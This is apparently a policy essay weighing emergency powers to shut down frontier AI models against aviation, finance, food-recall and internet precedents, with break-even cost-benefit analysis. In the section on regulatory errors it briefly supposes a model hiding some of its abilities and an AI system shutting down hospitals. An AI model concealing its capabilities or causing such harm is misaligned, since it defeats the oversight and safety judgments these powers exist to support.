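American law lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue orders with immediate effect when an emergency threatens air safety. On 13 March 2019 the agency used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia and less than five months after another crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone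 else from flying it in the United States.

The FAA cited similarities between the two flights that pointed to a possible shared cause, but it did not have to prove what had caused the crashes. The order would last until the FAA decided that the emergency was over. Boeing and the airlines could still get permits for test and repair flights, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would also let officials act on preliminary evidence, but it would not allow court review during the provisional stage.

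Groundings are rare. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) noted that the FAA had not grounded a new type of aircraft since the Boeing 787, whose batteries caught fire in 2013. The FAA grounded many 737 MAX 9s for less than three weeks in January 2024, after a panel blew out in flight. In November 2025 it grounded the MD-11, an old cargo jet, after a crash in Kentucky killed more than a dozen people. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that the FAA lifted that order months later, after approving Boeing's safety protocols. Some of FedEx's MD-11s began flying again on 10 May 2026, according to Air Data News.

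The FAA was slow to use its power to ground the MAX. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, so a faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. The House Transportation Committee found that in December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix that the FAA expected by July 2019.

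Waiting might have looked reasonable under the same estimate, because fewer than 400 of an expected 4,800 planes were in service. If the risk was equal for every plane in every year, the chance of another crash before July was only about 2 per cent. But the analysts had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allows four, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The second crash came three months after the estimate. An American grounding order would not have bound Ethiopian Airlines, but other countries would probably have followed the FAA, the plane's home regulator. In fact, dozens of them grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

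The grounding was expensive for Boeing. The company delivered 380 airliners in 2019, down from 806 the year before, and its revenue fell by 24 per cent (Boeing 2020). *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997* (Los Angeles Times 2020) reports that the company doubled its estimate of the total cost to $18.6 billion, about 18 per cent of its 2018 revenue. FlightGlobal breaks this down into $8.3 billion of concessions to customers, $6.3 billion of higher production costs, and $4 billion for stopping the production line and restarting it slowly. The FAA cleared the plane to fly only on 18 November 2020, after what it called a 20-month review, so the final cost was presumably higher.

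Most of that cost came from the defect rather than the American order. If the FAA had done nothing, Boeing would still have had to redesign the software, and airlines in much of the world could not have flown the plane. Boeing didn't abandon the MAX or move its factories. At the end of 2019, with the plane still grounded, Boeing had orders for more than 5,400 airliners.

Of the five powers discussed here, the FAA's power to ground a type of aircraft most resembles an order against a single AI model. Every copy of a plane or model has the same design flaw, so an accident with one is evidence about the rest. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required airlines to make specified corrections, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the plane again. But the FAA had itself certified the MAX and employed engineers who knew how it worked. The Commerce Department would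 know less about a model, and nobody can yet repair a model's behaviour as reliably as Boeing could rewrite one piece of flight software. A suspension that waited for a proven repair might therefore last a long time. However, many AI customers can switch to another model within days, while an airline that needs another plane may wait years for it.

### The short-selling bans of 2008

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. In September 2008, as banks were failing, regulators around the world feared that short sellers were driving down bank share prices. *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, a later paper, quotes the British regulator's fear that a falling share price would make it harder for a bank to borrow, which would push the price down further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used an emergency power to ban short sales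 of financial companies' shares from 19 September to 8 October. By law, such an order could last no more than 30 days.

Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, used daily data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries to measure the bans' effects. On 1 October 2008, bans covered almost a third of those shares. Some countries banned short sales of all shares, others only of financial ones, and a few imposed no ban, so the economists could make many comparisons.

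Beber and Pagano looked mainly at the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. A wide gap makes trading expensive. In the United States, the median gap rose by 243 per cent for banned shares during the ban and by 54 per cent for exempt shares. The financial crisis would have widened both gaps, so to isolate the ban's effect, they studied countries that had banned only financial shares and allowed for whatever affected the whole market each day. They estimated that a full ban widened the gap by 0.46 percentage points. When they matched each banned share with a similar exempt one over a shorter period, the effect was about twice as large. An investor who bought and later sold $10,000 of a banned share would have paid roughly $50 to $90 extra.

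The bans raised investors' trading costs and brought them little benefit. They did not support share prices, except possibly in the United States, where the government announced its bank rescue at about the same time. They also made prices slower to reflect bad news. By the end of the year Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had told Reuters that the costs "appear to outweigh the benefits" and that the commission would not do it again. Rules that only required short sellers to disclose their positions reduced trading costs.

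Bans on short selling did not drive stock markets abroad. Investors could partly get round them by trading options, and the damage was smaller for shares that had options. More worryingly, regulators tried again despite evidence that the bans had failed. Several European countries banned short selling in 2011, and more did so in March 2020.

The FAA grounded one product because of a suspected fault, whereas the short-selling bans stopped a whole activity, most of it harmless, and so removed the people with the best reason to look for bad news about a bank. A minister could make the same mistake by suspending every model above some size after one of them failed, especially if the order also stopped outside researchers from testing them. But a short sale cannot directly hurt anyone in the way that a model helping to attack a hospital can, so a precautionary ban on the model could prevent more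 harm.

### China's circuit breaker

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far in a day, so that traders have time to think. China introduced one at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7 per cent, according to the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT (2016).

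The market hit both limits on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on Thursday, when it closed within half an hour of opening. By then share prices had fallen 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since the end of December. The regulator dropped the rule that evening. Its spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2016), denied that the circuit breaker had been the main cause of the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive.

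Analysts told the magazine that the two limits were too low and too close together. Once the index had fallen 5 per cent, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do it at once. Economists call this a magnet effect, because fear of the limit pulls prices towards it. They disagree about whether it happened in China. Much of the fall there clearly had other causes, because prices in Hong Kong, which had no such rule, fell by 7 per cent over the same days.

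American exchanges have used market-wide circuit breakers since 1988 with far less trouble than China had. They now trigger at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and only the last closes the market for the day. They halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and stayed in force. China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days, and the difference in thresholds probably explains a good part of the contrast.

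Neither of the American AI bills would stop a model automatically, but the magnet effect could still appear because people act when they expect a shutdown order. A developer that expected one might rush to publish a model's parameters while it still could. Customers might all move their work to a rival at once and overload its servers. Section 8 would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, which is fairer but also gives developers and customers more time to act before an order.

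### Food recalls

Before 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally had to persuade a company to recall contaminated food or go to court. The Food Safety Modernization Act then let the FDA order a recall if there is a "reasonable probability" that a food is contaminated or wrongly labelled and will cause serious harm or death. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* sets out the steps. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food itself. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food at once, but must offer a hearing within two days. The agency can order the recall only after offering the hearing, and may instead drop the matter.

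The FDA has ordered a food recall once in 15 years. Its *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* describes the case, in which Triangle Pharmanaturals sold capsules of kratom, a plant product, that tested positive for salmonella. According to CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*, the FDA gave the company 24 hours to act, received no reply and ordered the recall. The FDA had started the process only twice before, and both times the company complied.

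Meanwhile, companies often recalled food. *Recall Litigation and Regulatory Trends* (Boyle, Fama and colleagues, 2026) counts 523 recalls under the FDA in 2025 and 431 in 2024, and considers those years typical of the past decade. At that rate, the agency has ordered about one in every several thousand recalls. The pattern is the same for medical devices. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that companies voluntarily made all 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and 24x7 reports that the FDA had used its power to order device recalls four times since 1990.

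The power to order a recall may work mainly as a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026) gives a recent example. On 15 March 2026, health officials linked nine infections, mostly in small children, to cheese and milk from Raw Farm, the country's largest producer of raw milk. The farm refused to recall its cheese until 2 April, and even then denied that it was to blame. The recall covered about $1.5 million of products. The FDA never issued an order, but the recall may have been slow, since people could have eaten the cheese during those 18 days.

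Officials rarely order food recalls, but that doesn't prove that the threat of an order makes companies recall food voluntarily. Most recalls were voluntary even before officials gained this power in 2011, because companies fear lawsuits and losing customers. Still, giving officials the power did not lead to many orders, and nothing suggests that American food companies shrank or left because of it.

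AI developers would have similar reasons to withdraw a dangerous model themselves, but they would lose more by doing so. A food company throws away one batch and sells the next, while a developer might have only one model that customers want. A laboratory can also confirm salmonella in a few days, whereas experts may argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. Voluntary compliance has another drawback that doesn't show up in recall statistics, because when a company gives in to a threat, no court examines whether the official was right. After the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its own model without receiving an order.

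### The "internet kill switch"

In June 2010 Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a Senate bill, S. 3480, that would have let the president impose emergency measures on critical infrastructure during a major cyberattack. Critics called it an internet kill switch. Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, replied in a committee statement that the president already had such a switch, if one was possible at all.

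He meant section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. During the Second World War, Congress amended it to let a president who proclaims a state or threat of war take over or close "any facility or station for wire communication". The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet 'Kill Switch'*, which quotes those words, calls the authority sweeping. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, says a 2010 Senate report read the section as allowing the president to shut down a network.

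The bill's powers were narrower. According to *Myth v Reality* (2011), a fact sheet defending the bill, the president would have had to use the least disruptive means feasible. Emergency measures would have lasted 30 days at a time, and Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The trade association CCIA answered that the bill left section 706 in place, so the new power was "at best redundant". It also feared that building the means to shut down critical systems would threaten internet freedom. Opponents of AI shutdown laws make both objections today.

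The bill became much harder to defend after the Egyptian government cut off the internet in January 2011 to weaken protests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that five days without it cost the country at least $90 million. TV Technology's *Cybersecurity senators say they wouldn't give U.S. president authority to kill Internet* reports that the three senators condemned the shutdown and defended their own plan, although S. 3480 had already expired. The Senate Homeland Security Committee described their next version, which also failed, as letting courts review which systems the law covered and stating that no official would have the authority to shut down the internet.

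No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, and a bill to repeal that power did not pass in 2020. Amazon, Google and Facebook all grew while it was in force. This is good evidence that a drastic power can exist for decades without frightening investors, although many of them had probably never heard of it. It is weaker evidence that investors would be as calm about a power aimed at a few named companies. Shutting down the internet would hurt nearly every voter and business in the country, so a president would need an extraordinary reason to do it. Suspending one company's model would be much easier politically.

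The bill's defeat also left the older, broader power in place. If Congress rejects both AI bills, officials will still have export controls, and a president might even try to interpret section 706 broadly enough to cover a data centre.

### Have industry's warnings come true?

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 25 per cent of the actual cost. The predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, the prediction was accurate or the evidence was inconclusive.

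Supporters of regulation often quote that result, but the economists' explanation makes it less reassuring. Total cost is the cost of each improvement, such as removing a tonne of pollution, multiplied by the number of improvements. For rules from the study's two main American agencies, which dealt with the environment and workplace safety, regulators underestimated the cost of each improvement about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs were lower than predicted largely because the rules achieved less than expected, sometimes because companies did not comply. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller too. New technology explained more of the lower costs where rules gave companies a financial incentive and let them find the cheapest way to comply.

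Most of the predictions also came from government agencies, not from the companies that opposed the rules. Industry's own predictions can be much less accurate. In 1974, after several workers at a plastics factory in Kentucky had died of a rare liver cancer, the government proposed cutting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, to almost zero. An estimate prepared for the plastics industry said this could cost $65 billion and eliminate about two million jobs. The government adopted a slightly looser limit. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that companies had spent about a quarter of the $1 billion that even the government's consultants had expected. Companies sealed leaks and captured escaping gas, and PVC production kept growing.

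The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is an example of the opposite error, underestimating costs. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404 makes managers report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. In 2003 the SEC estimated that this would cost the average company $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Without auditors' fees, the average was about $3.1 million, more than 30 times the SEC's estimate. The companies surveyed were larger than average, and costs fell after regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007, but the SEC's estimate was still far too low. The law didn't say how much checking was enough, and managers and auditors didn't want to risk checking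 too little.

The cost of a shutdown duty could also be underestimated. A rough estimate is 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. If that were 30 times too low, the duty would cost the company about 60 per cent of its revenue. An error that large seems unlikely for controls on a developer's own servers. A threefold error, which would raise the cost to 6 per cent, is more plausible if the rules don't define what counts as a working means of shutdown.

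### Industries that never appeared

All this evidence covers the cost of a rule to companies that survived it, but leaves out companies that were never founded because of it. Suppose a new rule cuts output by 2 per cent in eight industries and prevents two others from starting. Researchers who study only the eight survivors will find an average loss of 2 per cent, but the average across all ten is almost 22 per cent.

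In 1973, the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land in the United States because of the noise. Concorde could fly at full speed only over the sea, and for decades nobody built a successor. Perhaps the ban stopped an industry from developing, or perhaps fuel would have been too expensive anyway. Neither would show up in a comparison of predicted and actual costs.

Economists can sometimes estimate what a law has prevented. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined a 1962 law that made American companies prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and Peltzman blamed the law for most of the fall. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962, and that other countries also had fewer new drugs. Such estimates depend heavily on what the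 researcher thinks would have happened without the law.

The choice of cases in this section has the same weakness. Aviation, food, finance and the internet are all large industries, and an industry that an emergency power had stifled early on would be hard to find and compare. Frontier AI already exists, so a shutdown law cannot prevent it altogether. But the law could deter a company from publishing an open-weight model, for example, and effects like that would be very hard to measure.

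The data also leave out disasters that emergency powers prevented. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018, the Ethiopian crash would probably not have happened, and people would have blamed Boeing's losses on an overcautious regulator.

### When a power does harm

| Power | What it stops | Record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding aircraft | One type of plane with a suspected fault | A handful of groundings since 2013 | Billions for the maker and airlines, but also lives lost by waiting |
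| Short-selling bans | A whole kind of trading | Many countries in 2008; again in Europe in 2011 and 2020 | Dearer trading and slower prices, for little benefit |
| China's circuit breaker | The whole stock market, automatically | Closed the market twice in four trading days | Possibly panic selling |
| Food recalls | One company's contaminated product | One order since 2011 | Small |
| Section 706 | Any communications network | Never used against the internet | None visible |

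China's circuit breaker is the only one of the five that may have done harm before officials used it, because traders knew exactly what would trigger it and could see the market approaching that point. For the other four, having the power mattered much less than using it. Restrictions that shrank an industry or a field, such as China's ban on Bitcoin mining and the American limits on stem cell funding, applied every day and were not emergency powers.

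Food recalls and aircraft groundings apply to a particular product with a particular fault. Companies that make something else can carry on, and the maker can usually see what it has to fix. When California suspended Cruise, for example, Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The short-selling bans covered good and bad trades alike, and traders could do nothing to become exempt. By this test, an order that covers one model and sets conditions for restoring it would be much less harmful than one that closes a data centre and stops everything its customers run there.

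Officials also had practical reasons not to use the powers they seldom used. A food company usually recalls its product before the FDA has to order a recall, and a president who shut down the internet would face a political backlash. Section 706 is the vaguest of the five powers but was seldom used, so vagueness alone did little damage in these cases. But these reasons would not restrain officials who could use a vague power against one unpopular company at little political risk.

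Officials made both kinds of error. The FAA missed an emergency because it weighed a small estimated risk against a certain, very large loss. Financial regulators in 2008 faced a visible panic and acted on a theory that turned out to be mostly wrong. In an AI emergency, a minister could make either error. A developer's private report that its new model may be hiding some of its abilities would closely resemble the FAA's estimate of December 2018, and the minister might wait. If an AI system had just shut down several hospitals, the pressure would be closer to that of September 2008, and the minister might suspend every similar model, whether or not it had the same fault.

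## How can the economic costs be weighed against the risk?

A shutdown power is worth having if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs in upkeep, false alarms and deterred activity. Officials have little evidence for estimating the harm, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. They can still work out how likely or how large the harm would have to be for the power to be worth its cost.

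### Having a power and using it

A minister who is thinking of suspending a model today has a fairly narrow question to answer. The order is worth giving if

p × a × H > C

A shutdown order is worth issuing if p × a × H is at least C, where p is the chance that the model is about to cause harm, a is the chance that the order would stop it, H is the size of the harm, and C is the order's cost to society. Suppose the harm would be $200 billion, and an order costing $6.2 billion has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. The government should then act if there is at least about a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. Society would break even on orders issued at that threshold, even though about nine in ten would be false alarms.

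Legislators have to plan for many years, most of which will bring neither a real emergency nor a false alarm. The table applies the same figures to one large developer, with an assumed annual chance of 1 per cent for a real emergency and 4 per cent for a false alarm.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 1% × 30% × $200 billion | +$600 million |
| Justified orders | 1% × $6.2 billion | –$60 million |
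| False alarms | 4% × $6.2 billion | –$250 million |
| Keeping the means of shutdown | Engineers, staff and drills | –$50 million |
| Left over | | $240 million |

On these invented figures, the shutdown power is worth having if it deters less than $240 million of useful research and investment a year. The answer therefore depends on how much activity the power deters, and the evidence on that is weaker than on any of the other costs. If the power deterred nothing, its benefits would exceed its costs as long as there were fewer than about eight false alarms for every real emergency.

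A power to shut down frontier AI can be worth having even if using it today would be a mistake, because the minister who holds it can decline to use it. A minister with perfect judgement would never give an order that cost more than it saved, so the power could lose money only through its upkeep and the activity it deterred. The power may also prevent harm without being used, as the power to recall food perhaps does.

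### A break-even example

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $6.2 billion if an order stopped all its sales for 45 days. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real and that the order averts it, the harm would have to exceed about $62 billion for the order to be worthwhile.

That is far above the level of damage at which either American bill would allow an order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow one at $1 billion of damage or just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the AI Kill Switch Act at $100 million or ten deaths. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, 50 deaths equal $500 million, and $62 billion equals about 6,200 deaths. Even an order certain to prevent $1 billion of damage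 would justify stopping this developer's sales for only about a week.

| Chance that the order averts the harm | Harm needed to repay a 45-day halt | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12 billion | 1,200 |
| 10% | $62 billion | 6,200 |
| 1% | $620 billion | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | $6.2 trillion | 620,000 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds similarly low thresholds in all the current state bills it covers, at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Those bills mainly require developers to publish safety plans and assess risks, which costs little, so a low threshold suits them. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is low because it uses California's version of this threshold, but the Act attaches it to a much more expensive measure.

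A trigger is also only a minimum. A risk that meets it may be a thousand times larger than the minimum, and the Secretary of Commerce may decide not to act on a risk that barely meets it. For a small developer, the trigger could be about right. If a company earned $800 million a year, stopping its sales for 45 days would lose it about $100 million in revenue, and an order with a 10 per cent chance of success would have to avert $1 billion of harm to justify that loss.

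### Why revenue is a poor measure of the loss

Lost revenue is easy to calculate, but it can differ greatly from society's loss. In the invented example of a customer who moved to a rival, society's loss was only a quarter of the first provider's lost revenue. At that rate, the 45-day halt would cost society $1.5 billion, and the break-even harm would fall to $15 billion.

Lost revenue understates the cost of a halt when customers have no substitute. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) points out that a company doesn't necessarily collect the full benefit of its product. The customer in the example paid $100 for work worth $150. If nobody else can do that work, and the provider's chips and staff cost as much idle as busy, society loses the whole $150. The halt would then cost $9.2 billion, and the harm would have to exceed $92 billion to justify it. Customers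 could recover some of the loss by catching up on work after the model returns.

### Smaller orders and larger catastrophes

A much smaller harm can justify a partial order. Suppose one function, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, brings in 5 per cent of the developer's revenue, and officials suspend it for a week. The developer would lose $48 million in revenue. If the order has a 10 per cent chance of success, it is justified when the harm exceeds $480 million, which is below the FRONTIER Act's trigger. But a narrow order may be easier for attackers to get round. If its chance of success were only 2 per cent, the harm would have to exceed $2.4 billion.

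A short order can also give officials time to test a model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, that it would then do $50 billion of damage, and that an order would certainly stop it. Leaving the model running costs $5 billion on average, so a 45-day halt costing $6.2 billion isn't worthwhile. A five-day halt for testing costs $0.7 billion. Extending it by 40 days only if the tests show that the model is dangerous adds $0.5 billion on average, for a total of $1.2 billion. The gain is the option value of deciding after the tests. It would shrink if the tests were unreliable or took longer than five days.

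Even a small chance of preventing the largest catastrophes would justify the order's cost. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, a loss of $13 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. A 45-day halt would be worth ordering if it had at least a 1 in 2,100 chance of preventing a loss that large. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, a chance of about 1 in 550,000 would be enough.

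### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Under one common assumption, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and even a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. Under another, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People who are already comfortable then gain little from faster growth compared with what they would lose by dying, so the acceptable risk is much smaller.

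Jones found one important exception, which is that fairly large risks could again be acceptable if AI also cured diseases, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) considered a case without such cures and reached a much stricter result. Even assuming that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year, they concluded that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28 per cent.

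Both calculations concern whether to develop advanced AI at all, whereas a shutdown law is one way of reducing the risk while development continues. Jones's 2025 paper is more relevant because it estimates how much a country should spend on reducing the risk. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On those assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the figure is 8.3 per cent.

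Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best level drops to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed.

A loss of $6.2 billion would be about 0.02 per cent of US GDP. By Jones's standard, that is a trivial price if a shutdown order really reduces the risk of extinction, but too much if it does not. Supporters of shutdown laws can therefore draw a strong argument from the paper about the size of the stakes, but none about whether a shutdown would work.

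Agencies infer the value of a life from small risks, so it is also less reliable for large ones. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million. Nobody on an average income could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and the same arithmetic gives $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones allows for this by making each further sacrifice of consumption more painful than the last, but multiplying lives by $10 million, as in the break-even examples, does not account for it.

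### Learning about harms gradually

In other studies, society learns over time how dangerous a technology is. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a faster-growing new one that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems, so it makes sense to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where it would do the least harm and extend it to others later.

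In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and the harm would be one to five times the output of the sectors using it. Half of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Adoption across all sectors should then take about 40 years. If the technology grows faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because they assume that a more powerful technology does more damage. In the version published in 2024, they limit that result to technologies whose potential harms are large. AI has been adopted much faster than either timeline.

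The study does not cover shutdown laws, but its formula can help estimate what a dependable switch might be worth. If only 10 per cent of sectors could not switch back, instead of half, adoption should begin after about six years instead of 18 and finish after about 22 instead of 43. A country that can reverse a mistake has less reason to delay using a risky technology. Supporters of shutdown laws could count earlier adoption as an economic benefit, even if no emergency ever occurred. But a developer's switch provides only part of that benefit, because users such as hospitals and banks also have to be able to work without the model.

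Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that a technology's spread can be stopped but not reversed. They find that the safest rule is a cap on how fast a company may scale up, which the government raises or lowers as it learns more. Going slowly preserves the option to halt before the technology has spread too far. The cap is also the only rule of its kind that a government would still want to follow later, which bears on the commitment problem that worries investors. Their result supports a power to restrict training or release more than a power to withdraw a model that is already widespread.

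Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani compare three ways of controlling a risky product. A regulator can require approval before sale, order the product's withdrawal afterwards, or make the company pay for the damage. Without these controls, the company in their model would start selling at once and never stop, since it earns the same whether or not the product is safe. The best mixture depends on how much of the benefit goes to other people. Liability works well if the company collects nearly all of the benefit. If customers and the public gain a lot, liability discourages useful products, so the regulator should drop liability and be somewhat slower to refuse or withdraw products.

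They also found that the threat of withdrawal can make a company test its product for longer before release. If testing is cheap, a company that expects to lose its sales when harm is discovered later has a reason to look for that harm first. This is the opposite of the chilling effect opponents predict. However, harm in this model builds up steadily while the product is on sale, so the regulator has time to learn from it. An AI system that could disable a power grid in an afternoon would leave no such time, which would justify acting on much less evidence.

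Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, conclude that a regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm only when the expected harm is very large. For moderate harms they favor fines and investigation, because officials who care more about consumers than about profits would ban too much. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is close to a ban without proof, so the study supports reserving such orders for dangers well above the bill's minimum.

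The same study also gives supporters of shutdown laws a reason for caution, because the rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions leave the company with no reason to investigate harms itself. When the expected harm is moderate, evidence of it only exposes the company to a fine. When the harm is large, evidence may save the product from a ban, but the fine then takes all the profit. The analysis was meant for products that companies cannot easily change, such as asbestos. An AI developer can often repair a fault or block a dangerous use, so finding a problem early may still benefit the developer.

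*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers when a regulator should promise not to revisit an approval. Such a promise protects investors when undoing a decision is expensive. It would be hard to justify for a frontier model whose abilities people are still discovering months after release.

### Unknown probabilities and extreme losses

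All these calculations need probabilities that nobody has measured. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The survey shows that many specialists take the danger seriously, but a minister can't use it to work out how likely one particular model is to cause a disaster in the next 45 days, or whether suspending it would help. Break-even analysis at least replaces the impossible task of estimating the probability with the easier one of judging whether it is above, say, 1 in 10.

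The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. This can happen when the probability of a loss falls more slowly than its size grows.

| Loss | Chance, falling quickly | Average loss | Chance, falling slowly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
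| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0025% | $25 million | 0.04% | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.000125% | $12.5 million | 0.008% | $800 million |

If the chance falls slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail, each row adds more to the total than the one above, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Weitzman showed that under some standard assumptions the total is infinite, so society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Past data can't show which case applies, because nobody has seen the worst events.

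William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only under special conditions, one of which is that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), showed that if that fall is limited, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify spending more than a thin one. With Ian Martin, Pindyck later added that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot judge each on its own, because it would have to pay for all the precautions out of the same income.

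The critics are right that an infinite loss cannot guide policy, but a weaker form of Weitzman's warning still holds. An analysis of a shutdown power that left out all losses above $100 billion could miss most of the benefit. However, a large enough potential catastrophe would justify almost any order. If a 1 in 550,000 chance of preventing extinction is enough to justify a shutdown, a minister would need to distinguish it from a 1 in 55 million chance, which is not enough. No test of an AI model is nearly that precise. The minister could also imagine a tiny chance that the shutdown itself would cause a disaster, for instance by disabling a system that was defending the power grid. For extreme risks, it therefore makes more sense to ask for specific evidence of a danger and of a way to stop it than to multiply a guessed probability by an enormous loss.

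### The cost of delayed benefits

Lost revenue also leaves out what AI might have achieved during a shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for counting these benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that AI far more capable than people might prevent many of those deaths. He estimates that if it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life would rise from about 40 years to 1,400. Building it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below one in three.

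That calculation covers only people alive today, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as a complete guide to policy. In the paper's scenarios where AI becomes safer over time, the best course is often to wait, usually for a few months to a few years. A short pause just before full deployment looks better than a long one earlier. The mathematician Olle Häggström classes the paper as a case for speed, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*).

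Opponents of shutdown orders might like the argument that delaying AI causes deaths, because it sets a far stricter test than lost revenue does. Suppose AI will one day prevent a tenth of all deaths, and a 45-day order postpones that day by 24 hours. Roughly 17,000 more people would die. To offset those deaths, an order with a 10 per cent chance of success would have to target a disaster that would kill about 170,000 people.

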